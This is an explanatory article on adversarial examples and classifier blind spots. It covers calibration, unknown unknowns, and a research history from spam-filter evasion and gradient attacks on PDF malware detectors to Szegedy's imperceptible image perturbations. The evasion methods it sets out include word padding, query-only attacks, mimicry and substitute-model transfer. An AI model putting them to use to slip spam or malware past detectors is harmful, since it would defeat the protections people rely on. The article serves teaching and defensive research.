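# Adversarial examples, adversarial robustness and the search for classifier blind spots

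## Classifiers, confidence and three reasons to look for mistakes

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, or cat, dog or ship. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps labeling inputs correctly when they are altered this way. Research on the subject took its present form in 2013 and 2014, when a group of researchers found that alterations too small for a person to notice could change the label an image classifier gave to a photograph.

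Classifiers also fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Some of these failures are scattered. Others cluster in a region or kind of input on which the classifier errs systematically, usually called a "blind spot". The early papers on adversarial examples used the same term for what they had found, which raises the question of whether methods for producing adversarial examples also help find blind spots in untampered inputs. Understanding the answers requires knowing how a classifier computes a label and its probability.

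### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a list of numbers. The simplest image classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It does this once for each label, using that label's own weights and bias, and the total is the label's score. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, uses a four-pixel picture with brightness values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the labels cat, dog and ship. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the cat bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same calculation gives 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship (the lecture slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the bias).

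A deep network puts many layers of such sums in front of the last one, with a nonlinear step between layers, and this lets it draw curved boundaries between classes where a single layer can draw only flat ones. The final step is the same in both. It has to turn scores, which can be negative or enormous, into probabilities that add up to 1, and the standard tool is the softmax function. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

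$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the score for label $j$ and $\hat{y}_j$ is its probability. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.09, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier's label is chicken, and its *confidence*, the probability it gives to that label, is 0.69.

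The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores changes none of them, and chicken's lead of 1.2 over cat makes it about 3.3 times as probable whatever the absolute values. The probabilities also sum to 1 even when none of the labels fits, so if this classifier is shown a ship, it will still divide all the probability among cat, chicken and dog, quite possibly with most of it on one of them.

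### The loss and its two gradients

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, given the right label. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the right label. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss grows without limit as the probability on the right label approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

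The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that can change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For softmax with cross-entropy, the slope for each score is the predicted probability minus the truth, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the rest. With chicken as the right label, the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, so raising the chicken score lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it. The chain rule of calculus uses these slopes to compute the slopes for the weights, and training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope, using many examples.

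The loss depends on the pixels just as it depends on the weights. Hold the weights fixed, and the same chain rule gives a slope for every pixel. In the one-layer classifier it is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_k} = \sum_j w_{kj}\,(\hat{y}_j - y_j)$$

where $l$ is the loss, $x_k$ is the brightness of pixel $k$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects that pixel to label $j$, and $y_j$ is the truth for that label. Suppose that one pixel has weight 0.5 for cat, −0.2 for chicken and 0.1 for dog. Its slope is 0.5 × 0.21 + (−0.2) × (−0.31) + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.18, so brightening that pixel makes the prediction slightly worse. The full list of such slopes is the *input gradient*. It tells anyone who holds the weights which way to push each pixel to raise the loss. A customer who gets only labels and confidences from a web service cannot compute it directly.

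Researchers use a norm to measure how much an attack changes an image's pixels. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The max norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Shifting every number by 1 gives a max norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 388, and hardly anyone would see the difference. Changing one number from 0 to 255 gives 255 in both norms, so this change is smaller in L2 but far larger in the max norm. A claim that a classifier withstands small changes therefore means little without the norm and the perturbation budget, usually written epsilon, which is the largest change the attacker may make.

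### What a test score covers

Developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of training. Accuracy on the training examples themselves proves nothing, because a program that memorised every training image and looked up its label would score 100% and have no answer for a new one. A test set is informative because it stands in for a larger population. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* treats the matter as the estimation of an average. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many, and roughly 10,000 examples pin the error rate down to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20. (A stricter calculation, which does not lean on the test set being very large, asks for about 15,000.)

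That estimate is an average over one population, so it can hide a complete blind spot. Suppose one kind of picture makes up 1 in 200 of the inputs and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. In a test set of 10,000, that is about 50 mistakes, or half a percentage point of accuracy, which is within the margin of error.

The estimate also stops being reliable when the inputs come from a different source, which is called distribution shift. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, point out that this should be expected with the ready-made classifiers that companies offer as web services, since customers apply them to their own data, which probably differ from the provider's training data. How informative the test score remains depends on how the old and new inputs are related, which can't be determined from the inputs alone. Dive into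 Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which everything people used to call a cat is now called a dog and vice versa, while the pictures stay exactly the same and so don't reveal the change.

Deliberately altered images are even further from the test set. A random sample of photographs will almost never include one in which every pixel has been changed by a computed amount, so a classifier that scores 99% on the sample could get any score on the altered images.

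### Confidence and calibration

Accuracy is one number for a whole population. Confidence comes with each separate prediction, and this makes it tempting as a warning light. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its image classifier cannot confidently say whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic system that hands a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both arrangements need confidence to mean something. The property they need is *calibration*: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

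$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

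Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They suggested, without claiming causality, that this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all of its training images correctly can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence. During part of one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities became less reliable. This finding concerns the networks of 2017, and later designs may not have the same fault.

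They recommended *temperature scaling*, which takes little computation. It divides all the scores by a single number, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The developer fits this number on held-out examples. With a temperature of 2, the probability of chicken in the earlier example drops from 0.69 to 0.52. The order of the labels stays the same, so the accuracy does too. But the method assumes that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a study in which calibration and accuracy both got worse under distribution shift, so confidence is least dependable as a warning of mistakes on unfamiliar data, where it is most needed.

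A perfectly calibrated classifier still gets about 100 of every 10,000 predictions wrong when it makes them at 99% confidence. Its calibration doesn't show whether those errors are scattered at random or are all pictures of the same kind. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to all its classifiers before searching for errors, so that the errors it found would be systematic and not a by-product of inflated confidence.

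The standard term for a mistake that a classifier makes with low confidence is a *known unknown*. A mistake it makes with high confidence, usually above a stated threshold, is an *unknown unknown*. Researchers choose the threshold. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) sets it at 0.65, so the chicken at 0.69 counts as a confident prediction by that standard, although 0.69 is not very high. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes the usual practice when a model classifies pictures as cat or not cat. A person checks a picture only if the model's confidence is low, which catches known unknowns but misses unknown unknowns.

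### A white dog and an altered photograph

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain how an unknown unknown arises. All the dogs in the training pictures are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Nose shape and whiskers would help to tell the animals apart, but colour separates them perfectly, so a model can fit the training data using colour alone. Such a model labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. A test set collected with the same bias contains no white dogs, so testing does not reveal the error.

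They also created a version of this situation with real photographs. They split 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs into training and test halves, then kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half. Next, they searched the test half for animals that the model had confidently and wrongly labelled as cats. The mistakes were unevenly spread, and the search kept returning to a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs. It covered white cats much less, since there were few mistakes to find among them.

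A different case from the white dog starts with a photograph that a classifier labels correctly. Someone with access to the weights computes the input gradient, moves each pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this until the label flips, keeping the total change within a small budget. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but the classifier's confidence in the wrong label may be high, so this too can be an unknown unknown.

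Anyone with a white dog and a camera will run into the first mistake by accident, for as long as the model is in use. The second occurs only if somebody alters a photograph and submits it to the classifier. Aroyo and Paritosh similarly argue that manipulated images reveal what an intentional attack could exploit, while unmanipulated images that people can label reliably are better for showing how a model fails from day to day. They offer this as the rationale for a public contest to collect unmanipulated images and do not report a measurement of it. The claim is still plausible, because someone has to make an altered image deliberately.

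The true label is also much easier to get for the altered photograph than for the white dog. The altered photograph keeps its original label as long as the budget is too small to change what the picture shows, so a computer can produce thousands of such mistakes and recognise each one without human help. The white dog is unlabelled, among all the pictures that the model has confidently classified as cats, most of them correctly. Finding it requires an *oracle*, a person or other source that supplies the true label but takes effort to consult. A person can label a pet at a glance, but a medical scan takes a specialist's time, and a searcher who can get only a few hundred labels has to decide which of many thousands of confident predictions to check.

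Which of these mistakes are worth looking for depends on the purpose of the search, and Bansal and Weld say the possible purposes include attack, defence and understanding. An attacker wants an input that the classifier will get wrong. A defender wants to find such inputs first and change the classifier so that they no longer cause errors. Someone who wants to understand the classifier looks for inputs that it will encounter in actual use and misclassify with high confidence.

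## 2004 to 2013: evading spam filters, and paying people to find errors

Much of the early research on fooling classifiers concerned spam filters, because spammers were already fooling them. Spammers added harmless words to their messages and broke up suspicious words with punctuation. When developers adjusted the filters, spammers found new tricks. The typical filter was a linear classifier, so simple arithmetic can show how such an attack works.

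### Carrying a message under the threshold

Suppose a filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds 2. In a naive Bayes filter, the standard kind at the time, a word's weight is roughly the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. If "free" occurs in 12% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, its weight is ln 12, or about 2.5. If "syllabus" occurs in 1% of spam and 9% of legitimate messages, its weight is ln(1/9), or about −2.2.

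A spammer wants to send a message that contains "order" (1.0), "free" (2.5) and "pills" (3.0). The total is 6.5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer leaves the sales pitch alone and adds words from the other end of the scale, starting with the most negative weight:

| Word added | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 6.5 |
| syllabus | −2.2 | 4.3 |
| thesis | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| grammar | −0.9 | 1.7 |

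With three extra words, the message passes the filter and the reader still sees the whole offer. The spammer could also replace "grammar" with "noun", which has a weight of −0.7 and would bring the total to 1.9. The two words are equally good if the spammer wants to add as few words as possible, but "noun" is better if the aim is to add as few letters as possible.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game with payoffs. In its experiments, the spammer earns 20 for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 for each word added, so up to 20 words are worth adding. The filter earns 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks. With a penalty of 10, the filter gains by blocking a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be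 spam as legitimate. With a penalty of 1,000, the message must be about 500 times as likely to be spam.

They tested the game on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and the 481 spam messages it had received. At the penalty of 10, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered. After the simulated spammer added words, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, it missed 408.

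The new filter works out which original messages a rational spammer would have turned into the one that arrived. Such a spammer adds no more words than necessary, so removing any one of the added words must push the message back over the threshold. The message in the example meets this condition, because its total would be 2.6 without "grammar", 3.4 without "thesis" and 3.9 without "syllabus". The filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised in this way, and counts the sum as evidence of spam. It missed 93 messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms.

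Those results are for a spammer who behaves exactly as the filter's design assumes. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer is still attacking the old filter. They also let the two sides take turns for many rounds, and the game never settled when the spammer could add words. Words added in one round became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, they became signs of legitimate email again, and the filter's average payoff kept switching between two values.

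### Attacking a filter by sending it messages

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows the filter's weights. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. He starts with the spam message he would ideally send and one legitimate message that gets through the filter. He wants a message that gets through and differs from his ideal one in as few words as possible.

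Lowd and Meek's method for filters that record only whether each word is present starts from the legitimate message and treats it as the spam message with many changes. It undoes the changes one at a time and keeps each reversal if the result still passes the filter. Then it tries to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single different one. It stops when neither kind of step is possible, and Lowd and Meek proved that the final message then has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have to help the message pass at least as much as some pair of the current ones, so the method would have found that swap and continued.

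The attacker never learns the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Finding a small change that gets spam past the filter can therefore be much easier than learning how the filter works, which the attacker doesn't need to do.

Lowd and Meek tried the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter. Across all the settings, more than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker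 failed to find a word that changed the filter's classification of a message. The method also needed many test messages, with a median of 261,000 for naive Bayes and the full dictionary. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut this to 25,000, and they expected that knowledge of spam would reduce it further.

### Following the gradient

Linear filters are easy to evade because a word has the same weight whatever else the message contains. Many researchers therefore hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion. In a 2013 paper on detecting malicious PDF files, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear classifier succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's transformation of the inputs was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli (2017) quote this paper in *Wild Patterns*, a history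 of research on attacks, and reply that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure does not show that a better attack would fail.

The better one used the gradient of the classifier's own score. Šrndić and Laskov were among its designers, with Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online in 2017. Let $g(\mathbf{x})$ be the score of an input, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious input $\mathbf{x}^0$ and looks for

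$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}}\; g(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker takes small steps against the gradient of $g$ and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the budget. Crossing the boundary would be enough to evade detection, but the developer could undo that by shifting the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore pushes the score as low as the budget allows, which produces a confident mistake.

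This procedure can get stuck in places where the training data were sparse and the score is nearly flat. Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate inputs, and called it mimicry:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = g(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i}{h}\right)$$

The $\mathbf{x}_i$ are $n$ legitimate examples, $k$ is a function that grows as $\mathbf{x}$ gets closer to one of them, $h$ sets how quickly $k$ decreases with distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to similarity.

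Their first demonstration altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it 7. They had trained the classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), on 100 images. An SVM separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. The SVM labelled the altered image a 7 even without mimicry, when it looked only slightly like one; with mimicry, the image looked like a blend of the two digits.

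The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to break it, but adding one is simple, so the attacker could only increase the counts. When a linear SVM was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade it. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the permitted maximum, then moved on to the next keyword.

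An SVM with curved boundaries was somewhat harder to evade. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust at first, largely because their scores were flat around most of the malicious files, which left the attack no slope to follow. The attack succeeded far more often once mimicry gave it a direction.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know the classifier's weights. This attacker collects 100 files, notes how the target classifier labels them, trains a substitute on those labels and computes the attack on the substitute. Without mimicry, the altered inputs fooled the original classifier almost as often as when the attacker knew everything about it. The tendency of an attack made for one model to work on another later became known as *transfer*.

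They used the term "blind spots" for regions where data are scarce but the classifier still assigns the legitimate label. A blind spot in this sense may contain no misclassified files until an attacker puts a malicious one there. They suggested penalising such regions during training or adding the attack samples to the training data, and warned that either would probably make the detector flag more legitimate files.

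### Beat the Machine

In 2011 a group in New York was looking for mistakes that nobody had caused on purpose. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, describe a company that classifies web pages so that advertisements do not appear next to hate speech. If the classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, the company will usually never find out. Checking pages at random is hopeless, since fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain hate speech. Even if the classifier is right about 95% of the pages in each class, a checker has to look at about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed, and will come across about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged. (The paper gives the 95% as an error rate, but its arithmetic only works if it is accuracy.)

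Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find the classifier's confident mistakes, rather than the known unknowns that turn up when checking the pages it is least sure about. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit the addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, judged what the pages contained. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that fooled the classifier.

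The researchers revised the task several times. At first, workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers made the system show the classifier's output immediately. Most of the pages workers then submitted were harmless ones that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because these were easy to find. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classification was wrong. The researchers split the task in two, with one part for offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless and another for harmless pages that it had labeled offensive.

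Finally, they tied the pay to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one it got wrong with 75% confidence. Workers also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated 60% likely to be hateful.

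For comparison, human checkers looked at a sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. This standard procedure finds more mistakes than a purely random sample because it includes more uncertain pages.

| Classifier | Errors among workers' submissions | Errors in the banded sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

These rates per submission leave out the work of searching the web and seeing the classifier's classification before submitting a page, so they don't show that the workers were three times as efficient on hate speech. The stronger result is that in a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had rated the page harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the banded sample were close calls.

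Attenberg and colleagues then tested whether the workers had found isolated errors or whole areas that the classifier got wrong. They trained a new model on some of the workers' finds, to separate the offensive pages that the classifier had missed from the harmless ones it had flagged, and tested it on the rest. The model did well, so the workers' finds must have clustered around shared features. It did poorly on the errors from the banded sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds, so the two methods were finding different mistakes. Some of the clustering may come from the workers, since someone who has been paid for one page will probably look for more like it. But if the classifier keeps getting similar pages wrong, that is still evidence of a systematic error.

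They left open whether such finds can improve the classifier, pointing out that giving extra weight to a model's biggest mistakes helps some training methods and can ruin others. A 17-page journal version followed in March 2015, according to dblp's bibliographic listing, *Journal of Data and Information Quality, Volume 6*. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that machines work as if the data at hand were the whole world, while people are better at thinking of examples that could be missing. By then he was asking financial analysts to invent cases of misconduct that no one had yet caught. Other researchers later used algorithms for the search.

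### Two kinds of search

The projects differ in who searches, which inputs count and what earns a reward:

| Work | Who searches | Inputs allowed | What is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | A program that knows the filter | The spammer's message with words added or replaced | Getting through, minus the cost of the changes |
| Lowd and Meek | A program that can only send test messages | The spammer's message with words added or removed | Getting through with the fewest changes |
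| Biggio and colleagues | A program that follows the gradient of the classifier or a copy | A malicious input changed within a budget | The lowest possible score |
| Attenberg and colleagues | Paid people | Web pages | A mistake, with more pay for higher confidence |

Both the gradient attack and the web-page task favour mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. The attacker wants a margin of safety in case the developer moves the threshold, while Attenberg and colleagues wanted errors that no one would find by looking at the classifier's confidence.

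The choice of inputs matters more for what we can learn from a mistake. Like the white dog, the hateful pages that the workers found on the web already existed, whereas a spammer wrote the padded message to get past a filter. We can't tell from the workers' results how common such pages are, though, because the workers were looking for them.

### The dispute over 2014

Biggio and Roli date the first major work on adversarial examples to 2004, with Dalvi and colleagues. They also mention earlier experiments in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like materials. Histories of the field often begin in 2014, with work by Szegedy and colleagues that fooled deep networks using changes too small to see. Biggio and Roli call this starting date the main misconception about the field. In their view, later work on deep networks rediscovered much that was already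 known, including attacks through a substitute model.

Biggio and Roli both co-wrote the 2013 gradient paper, so they have a stake in who gets credit. The dates still support their account, and the paper does contain a gradient attack, neural networks among its targets, and a successful test of transfer. But they overstate its results when they credit it with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear classifiers. Its digit experiment attacked a linear SVM, and the nonlinear classifiers appear only in the PDF experiment.

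Biggio and Roli also describe the two groups' gradient attacks as parallel discoveries that started from different questions. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how an attacker could evade a detector. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned, and expected that a label would change only if the object or its background visibly changed. Biggio and Roli consider the smallest possible change a poor test of security, because a real attacker would use all the change allowed to make the classifier as confident as possible in its mistake. The spam and PDF attackers had no reason to make their changes invisible, because a spam message with three odd words at the end can still advertise pills.

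## 2013 to 2014: Szegedy and colleagues find imperceptible changes that flip labels

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, came across the effect in 2011. According to the lecture notes *What are adversarial examples?*, he was changing a picture step by step to make an image classifier label it as a different object. The label changed, but the picture looked the same. In an interview with Scale AI (*Christian Szegedy*), he says that he and his manager planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but that he was too lazy to write it. Almost two years later, his colleague Wojciech Zaremba suggested combining the finding with other people's curiosities about neural networks. Most of the other contributors dropped out, and what remained became *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues put online in December 2013 and revised in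 February 2014.

Szegedy and colleagues also studied what a network's units represent. A unit is a single number that a network computes in one of its layers. Researchers used to interpret a unit by looking for what the pictures that gave it its highest values had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random mixtures of units and found that those pictures had just as much in common. They concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's values taken together and probably not in single units. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, questions this in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He points out that people are very good at finding a theme in a random collection, and asks how much meaning the researchers would have found in pictures chosen at random.

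Either way, collecting real pictures reveals only what a network does with real pictures. The second finding concerned the space around them.

### The assumption

Researchers had argued that the many layers of a deep network let it generalise far from its training examples. It might recognise a car from an angle absent from the training pictures, even though the new picture differs from all of them in nearly every pixel. This argument assumes that the network can also do something easier, which is to give the same label to a picture almost identical to one it classifies correctly. For a picture $x$ and a change $r$ shorter than some small radius, the network should give the right label a high probability on $x + r$. Many older methods, including SVMs with curved boundaries, rest on the same assumption.

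Szegedy and colleagues found that changes people can hardly see, or cannot see at all, can make a deep network mislabel a picture. This violates the reasonable assumption that a change too small to see will not change the label, since it does not turn a dog into an ostrich. The researchers called the altered pictures "adversarial examples" and the places where they occur "blind spots". A blind spot in this sense lies right next to an input that the network classifies correctly. It need not be a kind of input, such as white dogs, that the network keeps getting wrong.

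### Searching for the smallest change

Biggio and colleagues had fixed a budget and pushed the classifier's score as low as the budget allowed. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the outcome and minimised the change. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a picture with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $l$ the label they want the classifier to give, such as "ostrich". The problem is

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

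The second condition keeps the result a valid picture, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The first condition makes the problem hard, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a loss, which changes smoothly:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

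The loss treats the target label as if it were correct, so lowering it makes "ostrich" more probable. The constant $c$ sets the price of changing the picture. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a value for $c$ and start from the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a step that lowers the expression. The optimiser, L-BFGS, uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than the current slope alone would. The box-constrained version keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.
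4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the expression stops falling, then check the label.
5. Try other values of $c$ and keep the smallest change that produces the target label.

A small example shows what $c$ does. Suppose a linear classifier has only two labels, the right one leads the target by 3 points, and the most effective change of length 1 reduces this lead by 2. The loss is then $\ln(1 + e^{3 - 2t})$ for a change of length $t$, and minimising $ct$ plus the loss gives these results (ignoring the limits on pixel values):

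| $c$ | Length of the change | Probability of the target label | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 0 | 0.05 | original |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | original |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 0.55 | target |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.75 | target |
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 0.95 | target |

The smallest change that ties the two labels has length 1.5, and the search approaches it as $c$ rises towards 1. So the best $c$ is the largest one that still produces the target label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum $c$, and a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also describes trying larger and larger values until one succeeds. Both descriptions are backwards for the formula as Szegedy and colleagues printed it. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) gets the direction right, since a large weight on the size of the change keeps the altered picture close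 to the original.

For a linear classifier like this one, the method finds the smallest change that flips the label. A deep network's loss has many dips, and the optimiser can settle in one that isn't the lowest. The changes Szegedy and colleagues found are small, but even smaller ones may therefore exist.

The table also shows that a change which barely flips the label leaves the classifier almost undecided. Szegedy and colleagues reported the network's labels but not its confidence, so we can't tell from their results how many of the altered pictures would count as unknown unknowns.

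### Ostriches and digits

The best-known examples come from AlexNet, an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that it classified correctly and altered them until it labelled all of them "ostrich". They measured distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. The average over 64 photographs was 0.0065, or about 1.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible in print, and they chose the printed examples at random.

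They also tested a network with about a billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube. With a simple classifier on top, the network could tell whether a picture showed a car. After small changes to the pictures, it no longer recognised the cars.

Most of the measurements come from smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Three of these models were linear and differed only in the strength of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two had two hidden layers, and one used an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its own input. The last column gives the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero.

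| Model | Error on unaltered test images | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of how large a change was needed to fool it. The network with layers of 100 units made less than a quarter as many mistakes as the linear model with the weakest weight decay, yet slightly smaller changes fooled it. Strong weight decay more than doubled the change needed to fool the linear models, but the model that benefited most misclassified one in five ordinary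 digits.

The table also shows that the effect occurs outside deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy complain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that people often treat the results as a flaw in deep networks, although linear classifiers have the same problem.

### Noise

Most small changes don't flip a label. If they did, the noise that every camera adds would make the networks fail constantly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, to images of digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.063, about one sixteenth as large, reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 200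 units to zero.

Neither network with two hidden layers misclassified any of the training images under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is more than the adversarial distortion for either network. At 0.3, they misclassified 5% and 4.3% of the images.

The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and a change in a random direction almost never flips the label. This explains why ordinary testing had not revealed the problem. Developers already trained networks on randomly shifted or distorted pictures, but Szegedy and colleagues considered this an inefficient way to cover the space around an example, because random changes rarely produce images that the network misclassifies.

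### Do other networks make the same mistakes?

The exact changes might have been specific to one training run, because each network starts from random weights and another network might be vulnerable in different directions. Szegedy and colleagues expected this, and tested it by running each MNIST model on the images they had altered to fool the others.

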